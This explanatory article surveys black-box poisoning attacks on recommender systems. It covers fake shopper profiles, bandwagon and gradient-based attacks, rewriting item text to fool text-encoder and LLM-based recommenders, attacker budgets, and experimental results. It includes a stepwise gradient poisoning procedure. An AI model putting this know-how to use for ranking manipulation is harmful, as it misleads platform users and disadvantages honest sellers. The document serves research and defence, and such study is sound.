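# Black-box attacks on recommender systems under limited interaction budgets

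## How recommenders rank items and how outsiders can influence them

A recommender system is software that picks which few products, films, songs or posts to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, streaming services, news sites and social networks run such systems. A place near the top of the list brings sales or attention, which gives sellers and others a reason to manipulate the system. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists methods of manipulation from as early as 2004. Many published methods assume that the attacker holds the system's internal data or can test it without limit. An outsider to a real platform has only a few accounts, perhaps an item listing of their own, and the recommendations that any visitor can see. Attacks from that position are called black-box attacks under a limited interaction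 budget.

### From recorded purchases to a ranked list

Most recommenders begin with a record of which users bought, watched or clicked which items. *Collaborative filtering*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, lays this record out as a table with one row per user and one column per item. The table below does the same for an imaginary shop, with 1 marking a purchase.

| | Kettle | Teapot | Mug | Lamp | Tray |
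|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Cleo | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Dev | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | | | | 1 | |

Ana owns a kettle and a teapot, and the shop has to decide whether to show her a mug, a lamp or a tray first. It could use co-occurrence, the number of shoppers who bought two given items, and score each item by adding its counts with the kettle and the teapot. Ben and Cleo both own a kettle and a mug, and Ben also owns a teapot, so the mug scores 2 + 1 = 3. Nobody with a kettle or a teapot has bought a lamp or a tray, so those two score 0.

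Amazon's early recommendations grew out of the same idea. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the company looked up items related to each of a visitor's recent purchases. Plain counts would have put bestsellers such as Harry Potter books and trash bags at the top of everyone's list, so Amazon's researchers treated item B as related to item A when buyers of A were more likely to buy B than the average customer was. In the toy shop, two of the three kettle owners have a mug, compared with two of all five shoppers, so the kettle adds 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27 to the mug's score. The teapot adds 0.10. The final scores are 0.37 for the mug, −0.40 for the tray and −0.80 for the lamp.

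Amazon took several more years to notice that people who buy a given item tend to buy more of everything, and to correct for it. The correction matters for manipulation because an account that buys half the catalogue then provides little evidence that any two items belong together.

Many recommenders use embeddings instead of counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item. Google's *Matrix factorization* describes a method in which training adjusts these numbers until the dot product of a user's list and an item's list (multiply them pair by pair, then add) is close to the entry in the table. The dot products for the blank cells then serve as scores. With two numbers for each user and item, and blanks treated as zeros, the best fit to the toy table gives Ana (0.777, 0), the mug (0.777, 0), the lamp (0, 1.082) and the tray (0, 0.669). The model had no information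 about what the items are, but the first number now represents tea items and the second represents the lamp and tray. Ana's score for the mug is 0.777 × 0.777 + 0 × 0 = 0.60, and her scores for the lamp and the tray are 0.

The dot product is still in use. The social network X published the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that the system finds posts from accounts a user does not follow by computing the dot product of the user's embedding with that of each candidate post and keeping the highest-scoring posts. A larger model then ranks these together with posts from followed accounts, according to the description that X (2026) published with the code. A post from an account the user does not follow therefore reaches the larger model only if its dot product is high enough.

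### What two fake shoppers can do

Suppose the tray's seller opens two accounts and uses each to buy a kettle, a teapot and a tray. Each account and its purchases make up a fake profile. The shop updates its scores using seven shoppers instead of five, and Ana's list changes as follows.

| Scoring rule | Mug | Tray | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counts, before | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain counts, after | 3 | 4 | 0 |
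| Difference from the average shopper, before | 0.37 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Difference from the average shopper, after | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.57 |
| Embeddings, before | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, after | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.09 |

The tray rises from a tie for last place to first under plain counts and to a clear second under embeddings. In the embeddings, the fake purchases give the tray a share of the "tea" number, so its embedding becomes (0.641, 0.883) and Ana's becomes (0.711, −0.184). Under the rule modelled on Amazon's, the order does not change, but the gap nearly closes, and a third fake profile would put the tray ahead by 0.10 to 0.03.

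Whether the same six purchases succeed, partly succeed or fail therefore depends on a scoring rule that the seller cannot see. The example also overstates the attacker's influence, because the attacker's accounts make up two sevenths of the shop's customers. On a real platform, a few accounts would be a tiny share.

The seller chose the tray's companion items for their popularity. More shoppers own a kettle than anything else, and tying a target item to popular ones is an old tactic called the bandwagon attack. Popularity is a strong signal even without manipulation. When Amazon's researchers first tried a neural network for recommending films on Prime Video, a list of the previous two weeks' most popular rentals performed better.

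In their survey, Wang and colleagues formulate the general problem as one optimisation inside another. In the inner problem, the platform fits its model to all the recorded data, real and fake. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the fake data so that the fitted model behaves as the attacker wants. Testing a candidate set of fake purchases therefore means retraining the model, which an outsider cannot do with the recommender under attack (the victim model). Many attackers in the literature instead train their own stand-in, called a surrogate model, and design the fake profiles against it. The attack transfers if it also works on the victim model, and the toy figures give some idea of why it might not.

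### Items known by a code and items known by their content

The model above identified each item only by its name and learned an embedding for that name from purchases alone. Recommenders built this way are called ID-based, and they handle new items poorly. According to Google's *Collaborative filtering advantages & disadvantages*, an item that was absent from training has no embedding, so the model cannot score it. Retraining has limited benefit when the item has only a handful of purchases, because these are too few to place it accurately. This is called the cold-start problem.

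An ID-free recommender gets an item's embedding from its content. *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a language model turns the title, brand and description into numbers that the recommender works from. A newly listed "bamboo tea tray" would have an embedding close to those of teapots before anyone had bought it. Other recommenders do the same with pictures, and many ID-based ones supplement their learned embeddings with text.

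For years, recommenders read items' content mostly to handle new items, because learned codes gave better results on everything else. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this comparison by changing only the part of the recommender that represents items. It measured how often a user's actual next choice appeared among the top ten recommendations. With SASRec, a model that represents each user by the sequence of items they have chosen, this happened for 17.71% of users with learned codes and 18.68% with a text encoder on a Microsoft news dataset. Using cover images beat learned codes by similarly small margins on clothing and short videos.

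The result depended on the model around the encoder. With DSSM, a simpler design that represents each user by a code, content did worse than learned codes on all three datasets, and much worse on the two with images. Learned codes also did slightly better on the most popular news items, and the best image-based model took more than a hundred times as much computing to train. Yuan and colleagues knew of no platform that had deployed a recommender trained this way. Those findings date from 2023, but they explain why an item's wording came to matter in security research. Once text can stand in for purchase history, whoever writes the text, usually the seller on a marketplace, has some influence on the ranking.

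### What an outsider can change, and when the change takes effect

An outsider can alter the recorded interactions through accounts they control, and can alter the content of items they list. Either change can take effect when the platform trains or updates its model, or later, when the trained model ranks items for a user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It uses "poisoning" only for attacks during training. The attacks it lists on trained models include evasion, in which the attacker modifies the input to change the prediction.

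Fake interactions work mostly through training. The two shoppers in the example had no effect on Ana until the shop recalculated its scores. Some recommenders respond to a purchase at once because they recompute the user's embedding from recent activity, but this changes only the list shown to the account that made the purchase, and the attacker wants to change other people's lists.

Changing an item's text can affect its ranking in an ID-free recommender without fake accounts or retraining. If the tray's seller rewrites the description, the recommender encodes the new text, which changes the tray's embedding and therefore its dot product with every user's embedding. The same rewriting has no direct effect on a purely ID-based recommender, because the text is not an input; it could help only by persuading real people to click. The literature uses the term "poisoning" loosely here. Wang, Gao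 and colleagues describe rewriting text as poisoning a recommender, but their formal definition has the attacker adjust the text against a model already fitted to clean data, which is closer to evasion in NIST's scheme. If the rewritten text is also used in the next round of training, it does poison the model.

### Goals, knowledge and how researchers score an attack

The tray's seller was carrying out a promotion attack, which tries to get a target item into as many users' recommendation lists as possible. A demotion attack pushes an item, typically a rival's product, down or off the lists. The survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues attributes both mainly to individual vendors, and attributes attacks that degrade recommendations in general to the platform's competitors. Some attackers may have motives other than money. For example, someone who alters headlines or images on a news service could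 steer false stories towards chosen readers. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on recommenders whose training is spread over users' own devices, considers targeted attacks more harmful in practice than general ones, because they can bias what people see without a noticeable overall decline in recommendations.

Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker uses the victim model's parameters, gradients (the signals that guide its training) or embeddings, and usually its training data as well. NIST justifies studying such a strong attacker as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker uses none of the model's internals and can at most query it. For a recommender, a query is one observation of the list the model returns for a given account or history. NIST calls the range between the two grey-box, which includes attackers who know a model's architecture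 but not its parameters. Anyone who has read X's published code but doesn't have the trained model is in roughly that position.

Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different levels of access. *AlignPoison* (2026) studies recommenders that generate suggestions much as a language model generates text. Its black-box attacker can see the full catalogue, submit any invented history and read the top recommendations, but cannot see real users' histories. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) also calls its setting black-box, but its attacker can read some or all of the victim's training data. A result from one of these settings may not hold in the other, and neither setting necessarily matches what an outsider to a particular platform can see or has the budget to do.

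The usual measure of success is the hit ratio, HR@K, the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the target item. With several target items, researchers average over them. In the toy shop, HR@1 under plain counts covers only the five real shoppers. Each shopper's list leaves out items they already own, and ties go to the item further left in the table. Before the attack, the tray is first only on Eva's list, so HR@1 is 1/5, or 20%. Afterwards it is first on Ana's, Ben's and Eva's lists, so HR@1 is 60%. Dev can never be a hit because Dev already owns a tray.

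HR@K ignores an item's position within the top K. After the attack, the tray ranks second in Cleo's list and first in three other shoppers' lists, and all four count equally towards an HR@2 of 80%. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, NDCG@K, takes position into account. For a single target item, each user contributes 1/log₂(position + 1) if the item is within the top K and 0 otherwise. The formula gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG@2 after the attack is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.63 + 0)/5, or about 0.73.

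Both measures are also used to evaluate attacks, which can cause confusion. When Yuan and colleagues report HR@10, a hit is the item that the user went on to choose, so a high figure means the recommender is accurate. In research on promotion attacks, a hit is the attacker's item, and a high figure means the attack succeeded. Accuracy and attack success can both be high at once, since one unwanted item in a list of ten may displace nothing that the user was going to pick, so an operator who watches only accuracy could miss the attack.

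## What an outside attacker can see, change and afford

Every account holder adds to a recommender's training data by clicking or buying, and every seller controls the wording of some listings, but few people outside the company can inspect the model. The table lists what a seller or ordinary account holder can usually see and change on a large platform that trains its recommender on its own servers.

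| | Can an outsider see it? | Can an outsider change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | No | Only through the data the model trains on |
| Embeddings | No, though a public text encoder may allow an approximation | Only through interactions or item content |
| Architecture | Sometimes, in outline or as published code | No |
| Training data | The public part, such as reviews and likes | Yes, by adding interactions from their own accounts |
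| Item popularity | Roughly, from bestseller lists and review counts | Slightly, with their own accounts |
| Recommendation lists | Those for their own accounts | Those for their own accounts; other people's only if an attack works |
| Item text and images | Yes, for every public listing | Yes, for their own listings |
| Accounts | Their own | Yes, by opening more, within the platform's limits |

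### Public pages and private records

Companies rarely give outsiders their trained models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in many industries. Only 7.7% reported that the public could obtain their model, and 6.6% their training data. By contrast, 49.1% made their model's outputs freely available, and 39.5% let outsiders submit queries. Query limits tended to be either very low or absent. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many allowed an unlimited number. Only 12% allowed between 100 and 100,000, the range that most published methods for copying a model require. The survey covered AI of all kinds, and recommenders differ from most of it because their users supply training data simply by using the service.

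Federated recommenders, which train on users' own devices, are an exception to the table. Participating devices receive the item embeddings and other shared parameters, so the attacker in *Spattack* reads these at every training step and lacks only other users' embeddings, which stay on those users' devices. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimates the missing embeddings from the shared parameters and from users' public likes, follows and comments.

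An outsider may at least learn the architecture of a centrally trained platform. On 15 May 2026, X updated its published ranking code with a pipeline that runs the process from start to finish. The code describes how the system finds and ranks posts, but the order also depends on what its transformer (a type of neural network) has learned. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls the release less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions of the code contained readable preferences, including one for Elon Musk's posts. A similar preference could now be in the learned parameters, where reading the code would not reveal it.

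Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. These are the most important criteria for suggesting content, and platforms must also give the reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change them. A seller might learn from such a statement that recent purchases affect the ranking, but the article does not require platforms to publish the model's learned values, which researchers also call parameters.

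Some of the training data is public, but it isn't representative. Anyone can read an Amazon shopper's reviews, but the products the shopper viewed or bought without reviewing are private. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that outsiders can also use research datasets from Amazon and the games store Steam. These datasets are snapshots, though, and the platforms train on newer and fuller records.

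Item popularity is easier to find out. Amazon's bestseller pages rank products by sales within each category, and review or view counts on other sites give a rough idea of popularity. This information is enough for a bandwagon attack.

An attacker can see recommendation lists only one account at a time. Many experiments let the attacker submit an invented history and read the resulting list, but marketplaces seldom let shoppers do this. To see what the marketplace recommends to someone who bought a kettle and a teapot, the tray seller from the previous section needs an account with both purchases on record. The seller's queries therefore use up accounts and recorded actions too.

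Sellers have the most freedom with their own text. In their work on ID-free recommenders, Wang and colleagues point out that a merchant can rewrite a whole description, since writing it is the merchant's job. They contrast this with most research on text attacks, where the attacker changes a few characters or words so that nobody notices. Their attack, TextSimu, rewrites an item's text to resemble that of popular items.

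### The attack as one problem inside another

The previous section described poisoning as one optimisation inside another. For a promotion attack with a limited budget, the problem can take this form:

M* = argmax over M of E(f, Θ*(M), U), subject to cost(M) ≤ B

Θ*(M) = argmin over Θ of L(f, Θ, D ∪ M)

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, and "argmin" the choice that gives the lowest. D is the platform's real data, and M is the data the attacker adds to it. The platform's model has architecture f and parameters Θ. The second line describes how the platform retrains the model, by picking the parameters that minimise the training error L on the real and fake data together. The first line is the attacker's problem, where E is the target item's exposure to the real users U, for example its HR@10, and B is the budget.

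In the toy shop, M consisted of two fake shoppers' baskets. If each basket contains the tray, it can be filled from the other four items in 16 ways, which gives 136 different pairs of baskets. A seller who knew the shop's records and scoring rule could recompute the scores for every pair and keep the best one. This quickly becomes impractical as the catalogue grows. With 9,247 items, the size of one Amazon Beauty dataset, an account that buys the target item and two others has more than 42 million possible baskets, and testing each one means retraining the model. White-box attackers avoid this search by using gradients, which indicate how a small change to M would affect the target item's score.

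An outsider lacks several of the terms in the formula and has to replace each with a guess.

| What the attacker doesn't know | Term lost | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and embeddings | Θ* and its gradients | Those of a surrogate model |
| Architecture | f | A guessed architecture for the surrogate |
| Training data | D | Public interactions, an old dataset or invented histories |
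| Other people's recommendations | E measured over U | Lists shown to the attacker's own accounts |
| Which fake data the platform filters out | M as it enters L | The assumption that all of it gets through |

*Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint on the attacker's knowledge to the outer problem in its version of the formula and leaves the inner problem unchanged. The constraint belongs in the outer problem because the platform trains on its complete records whatever the attacker knows. The attacker chooses M using substitutes for f, D and E, but the real f, D and E determine how well M works. Knowing less cannot improve the best attack available, but experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge are needed to measure how much it weakens that attack.

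Some attacks are simpler to optimize because they don't involve retraining the victim model. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, trained their victim model once and kept its parameters fixed. Fake profiles could still affect the model, PinSage, because it computes an item's embedding from the accounts that have interacted with the item, so new accounts change the embedding.

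Rewriting text simplifies the problem in another way. In TextSimu's formula, the platform fits its model to clean data, so the attacker only has to find wording that suits one fixed model and does not have to predict how the model will respond to fake data. The attacker still cannot see the model, however.

### How many accounts a percentage buys

Most papers state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the platform's users. Wang and colleagues describe even 0.1% as impractically high. In their Beauty dataset, which has 13,952 users, 0.1% is 14 accounts, which one person could manage. It is 640 accounts in their largest dataset, which has 640,066 users, and would be a million on a service with a billion users. Their judgement is reasonable if the dataset represents a very large platform, but it does not reflect the number of accounts needed in their own experiment.

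Mao and colleagues do a similar calculation for a platform with a million users, where 1% means 10,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. They limit their own attacker to 0.1% because many sites restrict registrations from a single device or internet address, and because acquiring and running accounts takes money and labour. Their lower limit of 0.05% is based on the size of one of their datasets, not on what attackers can afford. MovieLens 1M has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% is three accounts and 0.01% would be less than one.

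A share of all users may also be the wrong unit. Suppose a million new customers join the toy shop and buy only garden tools. The seller's two fake accounts fall from 29% of all customers to 0.0002%. Under plain counts, the tray still beats the mug on Ana's list by 4 to 3, because none of the newcomers bought anything for making tea. Under the rule modelled on Amazon's, the tray moves from narrowly behind the mug to ahead of it, by 0.90 to 0.65. That rule subtracts the rate at which the average customer buys an item, which is now close to zero for the tray.

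Under these two rules, the fake accounts have to outweigh the real people who bought the companion items, regardless of how many other customers the shop has. A bestselling kettle may have many thousands of buyers and a specialist tea whisk only a few dozen, so the same ten accounts could have a large effect through the whisk and none through the kettle. Models that learn embeddings may behave differently, since all items share the same few numbers. Even so, multiplying a percentage from a small dataset by a large platform's user count gives at best a rough idea of how many accounts an attacker would need.

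The number of accounts is only one part of the interaction budget. In Fan and colleagues' CopyAttack, the attacker can inject at most 30 profiles. On the smaller of their two film datasets, those profiles contained 695 films each on average, about 30 times as many as an ordinary user's profile, so all 30 would contain about 20,900 recorded actions. The attacker also has 50 other accounts, set up in advance, to check whether the target item has started to appear in recommendations.

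*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits its attack, PUDA, to fake accounts equal to 2% of users, each with an average number of interactions. On the paper's version of the Beauty dataset, this means 805 accounts and about 7,100 interactions to promote five items. If the platform counted only purchases, the attacker would have to make about 7,100 purchases. A seller would presumably compare their cost with the profit from extra sales, and Grosse and colleagues argue that threat models should include such comparisons.

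The table compares the account budgets. The last column applies each experiment's percentage to a platform with a million users, with the reservations above.

| Attack | Fake accounts in the experiments | Share of users | Same share of a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack (2020), injected profiles only | Up to 30 | 0.08–0.16% | 800–1,600 |
| CopyAttack (2020), with the 50 observing accounts | Up to 80 | 0.21–0.42% | 2,100–4,200 |
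| IndirectAD (2025), on MovieLens 1M | About 3–6 | 0.05–0.1% | 500–1,000 |
| TextSimu (2025), text only | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| PUDA (2026) | 121, 598 and 805 | 2% | 20,000 |

The budgets have not fallen steadily over time. PUDA, the most recent attack in the table, has the largest budget. Another 2026 attack, from Zhang, Li and colleagues' *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, used 60, 402 and 3,345 poisoned users on three datasets, about 1% of the users in each. Researchers studying other kinds of AI often assume much larger budgets. In most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data.

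### Assumptions that papers reject and keep

Papers on these attacks commonly begin by calling the assumptions behind earlier attacks unrealistic. The criticism is often fair, but the new attack tends to rely on a strong assumption too.

Fan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that complete access to the victim model and its data was not realistic. CopyAttack works without this access but needs complete user histories from a second service. It copies profiles from Flixster or Netflix data into a recommender trained on MovieLens data, which requires the two services to have many films in common. It also assumes that the attacker can check 50 observing accounts after every three injections and that the platform responds immediately.

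Two years later, Rong and colleagues criticized an earlier attack on federated recommenders for needing to control 10% of users, which they considered close to unaffordable. They also said attacks using more than 20% of all interactions were often impractical. Their own attack used 3% of users, which would be 30,000 accounts on a service with a million users. It also relied on shared parameters, which outsiders don't receive when a recommender is trained centrally.

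PUDA attacks recommenders in which a language model picks the next item by following a system prompt (a written instruction). The attacker has neither the prompt nor the model, because Zhao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an outsider would have them. They list TextSimu among the methods with unrealistic assumptions, but this seems inconsistent with TextSimu's stated threat model, in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the recommender and can only collect popular items and check some recommendations.

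PUDA's attacker is better equipped in other ways. They have 20% of the real interactions, which Zhao and colleagues present as a realistic amount for an attacker to obtain. Rong and colleagues had criticised exactly that level. The attacker also controls 2% of accounts, twenty times the share that the TextSimu paper calls impractically high, although the two papers share three authors. Zhao and colleagues justify the 2% as common practice in earlier experiments. The surrogate and victim models also both come from Meta's Llama family, with about one and three billion parameters respectively, a closer match than an outsider could count on.

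Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker has no training data, only a limited number of recommendation lists, but one step of their method ranks possible companion items by how often they occur with the target item in "historical logs". A seller might estimate these frequencies from the "frequently bought together" panels on public pages, and the algorithm also accepts category similarity as a substitute. An outside attacker may therefore be able to manage without the logs, but the results would depend on how good the substitute was.

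*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) defines "black-box" only by the attacker's knowledge of the target system. An attacker who holds a fifth of the interaction data and controls thousands of accounts can therefore still qualify if the model itself is hidden.

### Arguments for and against white-box analysis

The main argument for studying white-box attackers is that they bound the worst case. An attacker who knows the parameters can always ignore them, so the best white-box attack does at least as well as the best black-box attack with the same budget. If a recommender withstands every white-box attack within some budget, its operator need not worry about what a seller might learn later from a leak or a new disclosure rule. But researchers find these attacks by approximation, and a weak method can make a vulnerable model appear safe.

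A worst case can also be a poor guide to likely attacks. White-box evasion requires that outsiders can both obtain the model and submit inputs. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, this was true in 4.1% of cases, while the conditions for black-box evasion held in 34.6%. They conclude that research often overestimates what attackers can do, but they also found that every threat model they examined did occur somewhere. They call for more work on whether attacks transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data, which is the usual position of a marketplace seller.

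Insiders are another reason to take white-box attacks seriously. Engineers and contractors can see parameters that sellers cannot, and one of them might sell a copy. However, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, points out that the technical staff needed for one attack on a healthcare detection model could bypass the model altogether. Similarly, an employee who can edit a recommender's rankings does not need fake shoppers. The argument is weaker for someone who can read the parameters but not change anything, such as a former employee with a stolen copy. That person would still need fake accounts or rewritten text and could use the parameters to design them.

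The last argument is that a public text encoder can give a seller part of the victim model without any leak. An ID-free recommender may encode item text with a language model that anyone can download. If the platform uses that model without further training, a seller who identifies it can compute the same embeddings for any listing and measure how close a draft description comes to a bestseller's.

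The attacker can't see the further layers that the platform trains on its own interactions to turn the encoder's output into rankings. UniSRec, one of the recommenders in the TextSimu experiments, passes that output through an adaptor of this kind. A draft that is close to a bestseller in the public encoder's embeddings may therefore be further from it in the platform's own. This seems to matter little, at least for TextSimu, since Wang and colleagues report that knowing the victim model improved the attack, but not substantially.

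## Offline experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Researchers can rarely test attacks on a commercial platform, so they usually simulate both the platform and the attacker on their own computers. They train a recommender on a public dataset of ratings or purchases and measure the target item's hit ratio. They then add fake profiles to the data, retrain the recommender and measure the hit ratio again. The real users' records stay the same, so any change beyond the normal variation between training runs comes from the fake profiles.

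The same design can measure how much knowledge helps an attacker. The victim model always trains on the full dataset, but the researchers decide how much of that data and how much information about the model the attacker may use to design the profiles.

### Simple profiles and what they require

Early attacks followed fixed rules and needed little information. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* ("shilling" is an older name for manipulation with fake profiles), Lam and Riedl (2004) tested two of them on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, with 7,463 users and 3,404 films. Each fake profile gave the top rating to 22 target films and also rated every other film. In a random attack, those other ratings varied around 3.6 stars, the average for the whole site, so the attacker needed only a rough idea of how people rate films. In an average attack, they varied around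 each film's average, which the attacker had to look up, though MovieLens and many other sites display these averages.

Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 targets appeared in a user's top 40, because the median MovieLens user browsed about that far. The table converts their percentage changes into counts for two kinds of recommender.

| Fake profiles | Targets in the top 40, recommender that compares users | Targets in the top 40, recommender that compares items |
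|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 25 random | 4.6 | 0.60 |
| 25 average | 7.9 | 0.62 |
| 50 random | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| 100 random | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 100 average | 11.5 | 0.52 |

Knowing each film's average rating helped attacks on the recommender that compares users about as much as doubling the number of accounts. This recommender predicts a person's rating of a film from the 20 most similar people who have rated it. Every fake profile has rated the target film, so if few real people have, fake profiles can fill most of those 20 places. Consistent with this, Lam and Riedl found that obscure films were the easiest to push into this recommender's lists.

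The extra knowledge helped little against the recommender that compares items. That recommender predicts a person's rating of a film from their own ratings of similar films, so fake profiles can change which films count as similar but cannot contribute ratings directly. With 100 profiles, the average attack raised the targets' predicted ratings by 0.47 stars, compared with 0.07 for the random attack, but it put fewer targets into the top 40, so an attacker comparing predicted ratings would have chosen the less effective attack.

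These attacks used few accounts but many ratings. A hundred fake profiles made up 1.3% of users but added about 340,000 ratings to a dataset of one million. Real users had rated 134 films on average, and Lam and Riedl noted that an operator could easily spot accounts that had rated thousands.

A bandwagon attack needs only a list of popular items to pair with the target. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, tested a version in which each fake profile contained the target and 30 companion items, 3 from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and 27 chosen at random. The hit ratio was only slightly higher than with purely random companions on a small film dataset (0.81% against 0.78%) and lower on a music dataset (1.76% against 2.16%). However, this is a diluted form of the tactic, since the tray seller in the toy shop used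 only popular companions.

### How gradients improve a fake profile

A gradient-based attack calculates how each entry in a fake profile affects the target, instead of following these rules. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) derived this calculation for matrix factorisation, which represents each user and item by a short list of numbers.

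1. Give each fake user random ratings of randomly chosen items.
2. Train the model on the real and fake data together.
3. For each fake rating, calculate how a small increase would change the embeddings, and how that would change the target's predicted rating across all real users.
4. Move each fake rating slightly in the direction that helps the target, within the allowed range.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the ratings settle.

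The third step is the difficult one, and it is simplest to follow in a model with a single number per user and item. If the users' numbers are fixed, the best-fitting number for the target is

v = Σ(rating × u) / (λ + Σu²)

where both sums run over everyone who rated the target, u is each rater's number, and λ is a constant that stops the numbers from growing too large. Raising one fake user's rating by a star therefore raises v by that user's number divided by (λ + Σu²).

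Suppose three real people with the numbers 1, 1 and 2 have rated the target, a fake user has the number 2, and λ is 1. The denominator is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 11, so an extra star from the fake user raises v by 2/11, or 0.18. The target's predicted rating for a real user whose number is 2 then rises by 0.36 stars. If 300 real people with the same mix of numbers had rated the target, the rise would be less than 0.01 stars.

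The calculation uses the model's numbers for each user, its λ, and a list from the training data of who rated the target. An outsider has neither the model's values nor the list in full. Li and colleagues gave their attacker all of this information to test the worst case, partly because an insider might leak it. Their attack moved the target's predicted rating further than random ratings did. They did not report hit ratios, so their results give little indication of how many more people would have seen the target.

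Their formula treats real users' embeddings as fixed, although retraining changes those too. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found that all four earlier gradient-based attacks they reviewed left out part of the effect of retraining. Their own attack, which later papers call RevAdv, includes it. Training makes many small updates to the model, each of which depends slightly on the fake data. RevAdv stores these updates and works backwards through them to add up each fake entry's influence on the final model.

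Storing every update takes a lot of memory and time, so RevAdv can trace just the last few instead. In a test on artificial data with 900 real and 100 fake users, tracing all 100 updates gave the target an HR@10 of 57%, and tracing the last five gave 37%. On real data, Tang and colleagues traced the last 10% of updates.

RevAdv also handles purchases and visits, which have no star ratings to adjust, so the attacker has to choose which items each fake user interacts with. One experiment has 131 fake users and 14,000 venues, which means about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices. To use gradients, the attack treats each choice as a number that can vary smoothly, then rounds the result to yes or no.

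### Taking away most of the data

Huang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker sees only part of the training data. Their victim model, NeuMF, combines matrix factorisation with a small neural network. Computing exact gradients for it would have required too much retraining, so they used a shortcut.

They first train a copy of the victim, which they call the poison model, to recommend the target widely while still predicting real users' choices well. They then create a fake user who has chosen the target and use the poison model to predict what else this user would like. The 30 highest-scoring items fill the rest of the profile. They reason that adding a user whose choices match a manipulated recommender's predictions should push a newly trained recommender towards the manipulated state. They repeat this for each fake user, lowering the scores of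 items already used so that the target is linked to more of the catalogue.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and data, the attack raised the HR@10 of randomly chosen films on MovieLens 100K (943 users) from 0.25% to 0.46% with fake profiles equal to 1% of users, and to 1.51% with 5%. An average film appears on 0.59% of top-10 lists, since each list holds 10 of the dataset's 1,682 films.

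To test partial knowledge, Huang and colleagues used the larger MovieLens 1M dataset, which has 6,040 users, and added about 300 fake profiles (5%). They gave the attacker either a 30% sample of everyone's ratings or all the ratings of 30% of users. The table shows HR@10 for random target films, which was 0.17% without an attack.

| Attack | All ratings known | 30% of ratings known | 30% of users known |
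|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Bandwagon | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Gradient attack designed for matrix factorisation | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.35% |
| Poison model | 0.99% | 0.92% | 0.91% |

With partial data, the poison model lost little of its gain, while the gradient attack by Li and colleagues lost about half. The random attack lost none, and it beat both the bandwagon and gradient attacks. An attacker with incomplete records could therefore do worse with a sophisticated method than with a simple one.

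The drop in the bandwagon row is odd, because the most popular films in a 30% sample of a million ratings should be nearly the same as in the full dataset, so the profiles should hardly change. Chance may explain the drop, since this experiment used only five random target films. If chance can move a result by 0.2 percentage points, it could also account for much of the poison model's lead of 0.22 to 0.30 points over random profiles.

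The attacker in this test also had advantages that a marketplace seller lacks. They still knew the victim model's architecture and training settings, and their sample of interactions was random, unlike the public part of a platform's data. The sample also contained more than 20% of the interactions, and Rong and colleagues considered attacks that need that much data often impractical.

### Taking away the model

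In a separate test, Huang and colleagues let the attacker use all the data again but gave the victim's neural network a different number of layers. On MovieLens 100K, with fake profiles at 5% of users, HR@10 for random targets was 1.50%, almost the same as before. For unpopular targets, it fell from 2.06% to 1.41%. This was a mild test of transfer, because the surrogate and victim were both versions of NeuMF.

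Tang and colleagues tested their attack on more varied victim models. They designed 131 fake profiles on a surrogate called WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, using check-ins from the social network Gowalla. The attack promoted five popular venues together and counted a hit when at least one appeared in a user's top 50. The hit ratio on WRMF itself rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, a relative increase of 39%. It rose by only 7% on NeuMF, but by 76% on Mult-VAE, a neural network that reconstructs a user's whole history, and by 70% on a recommender that simply compares items.

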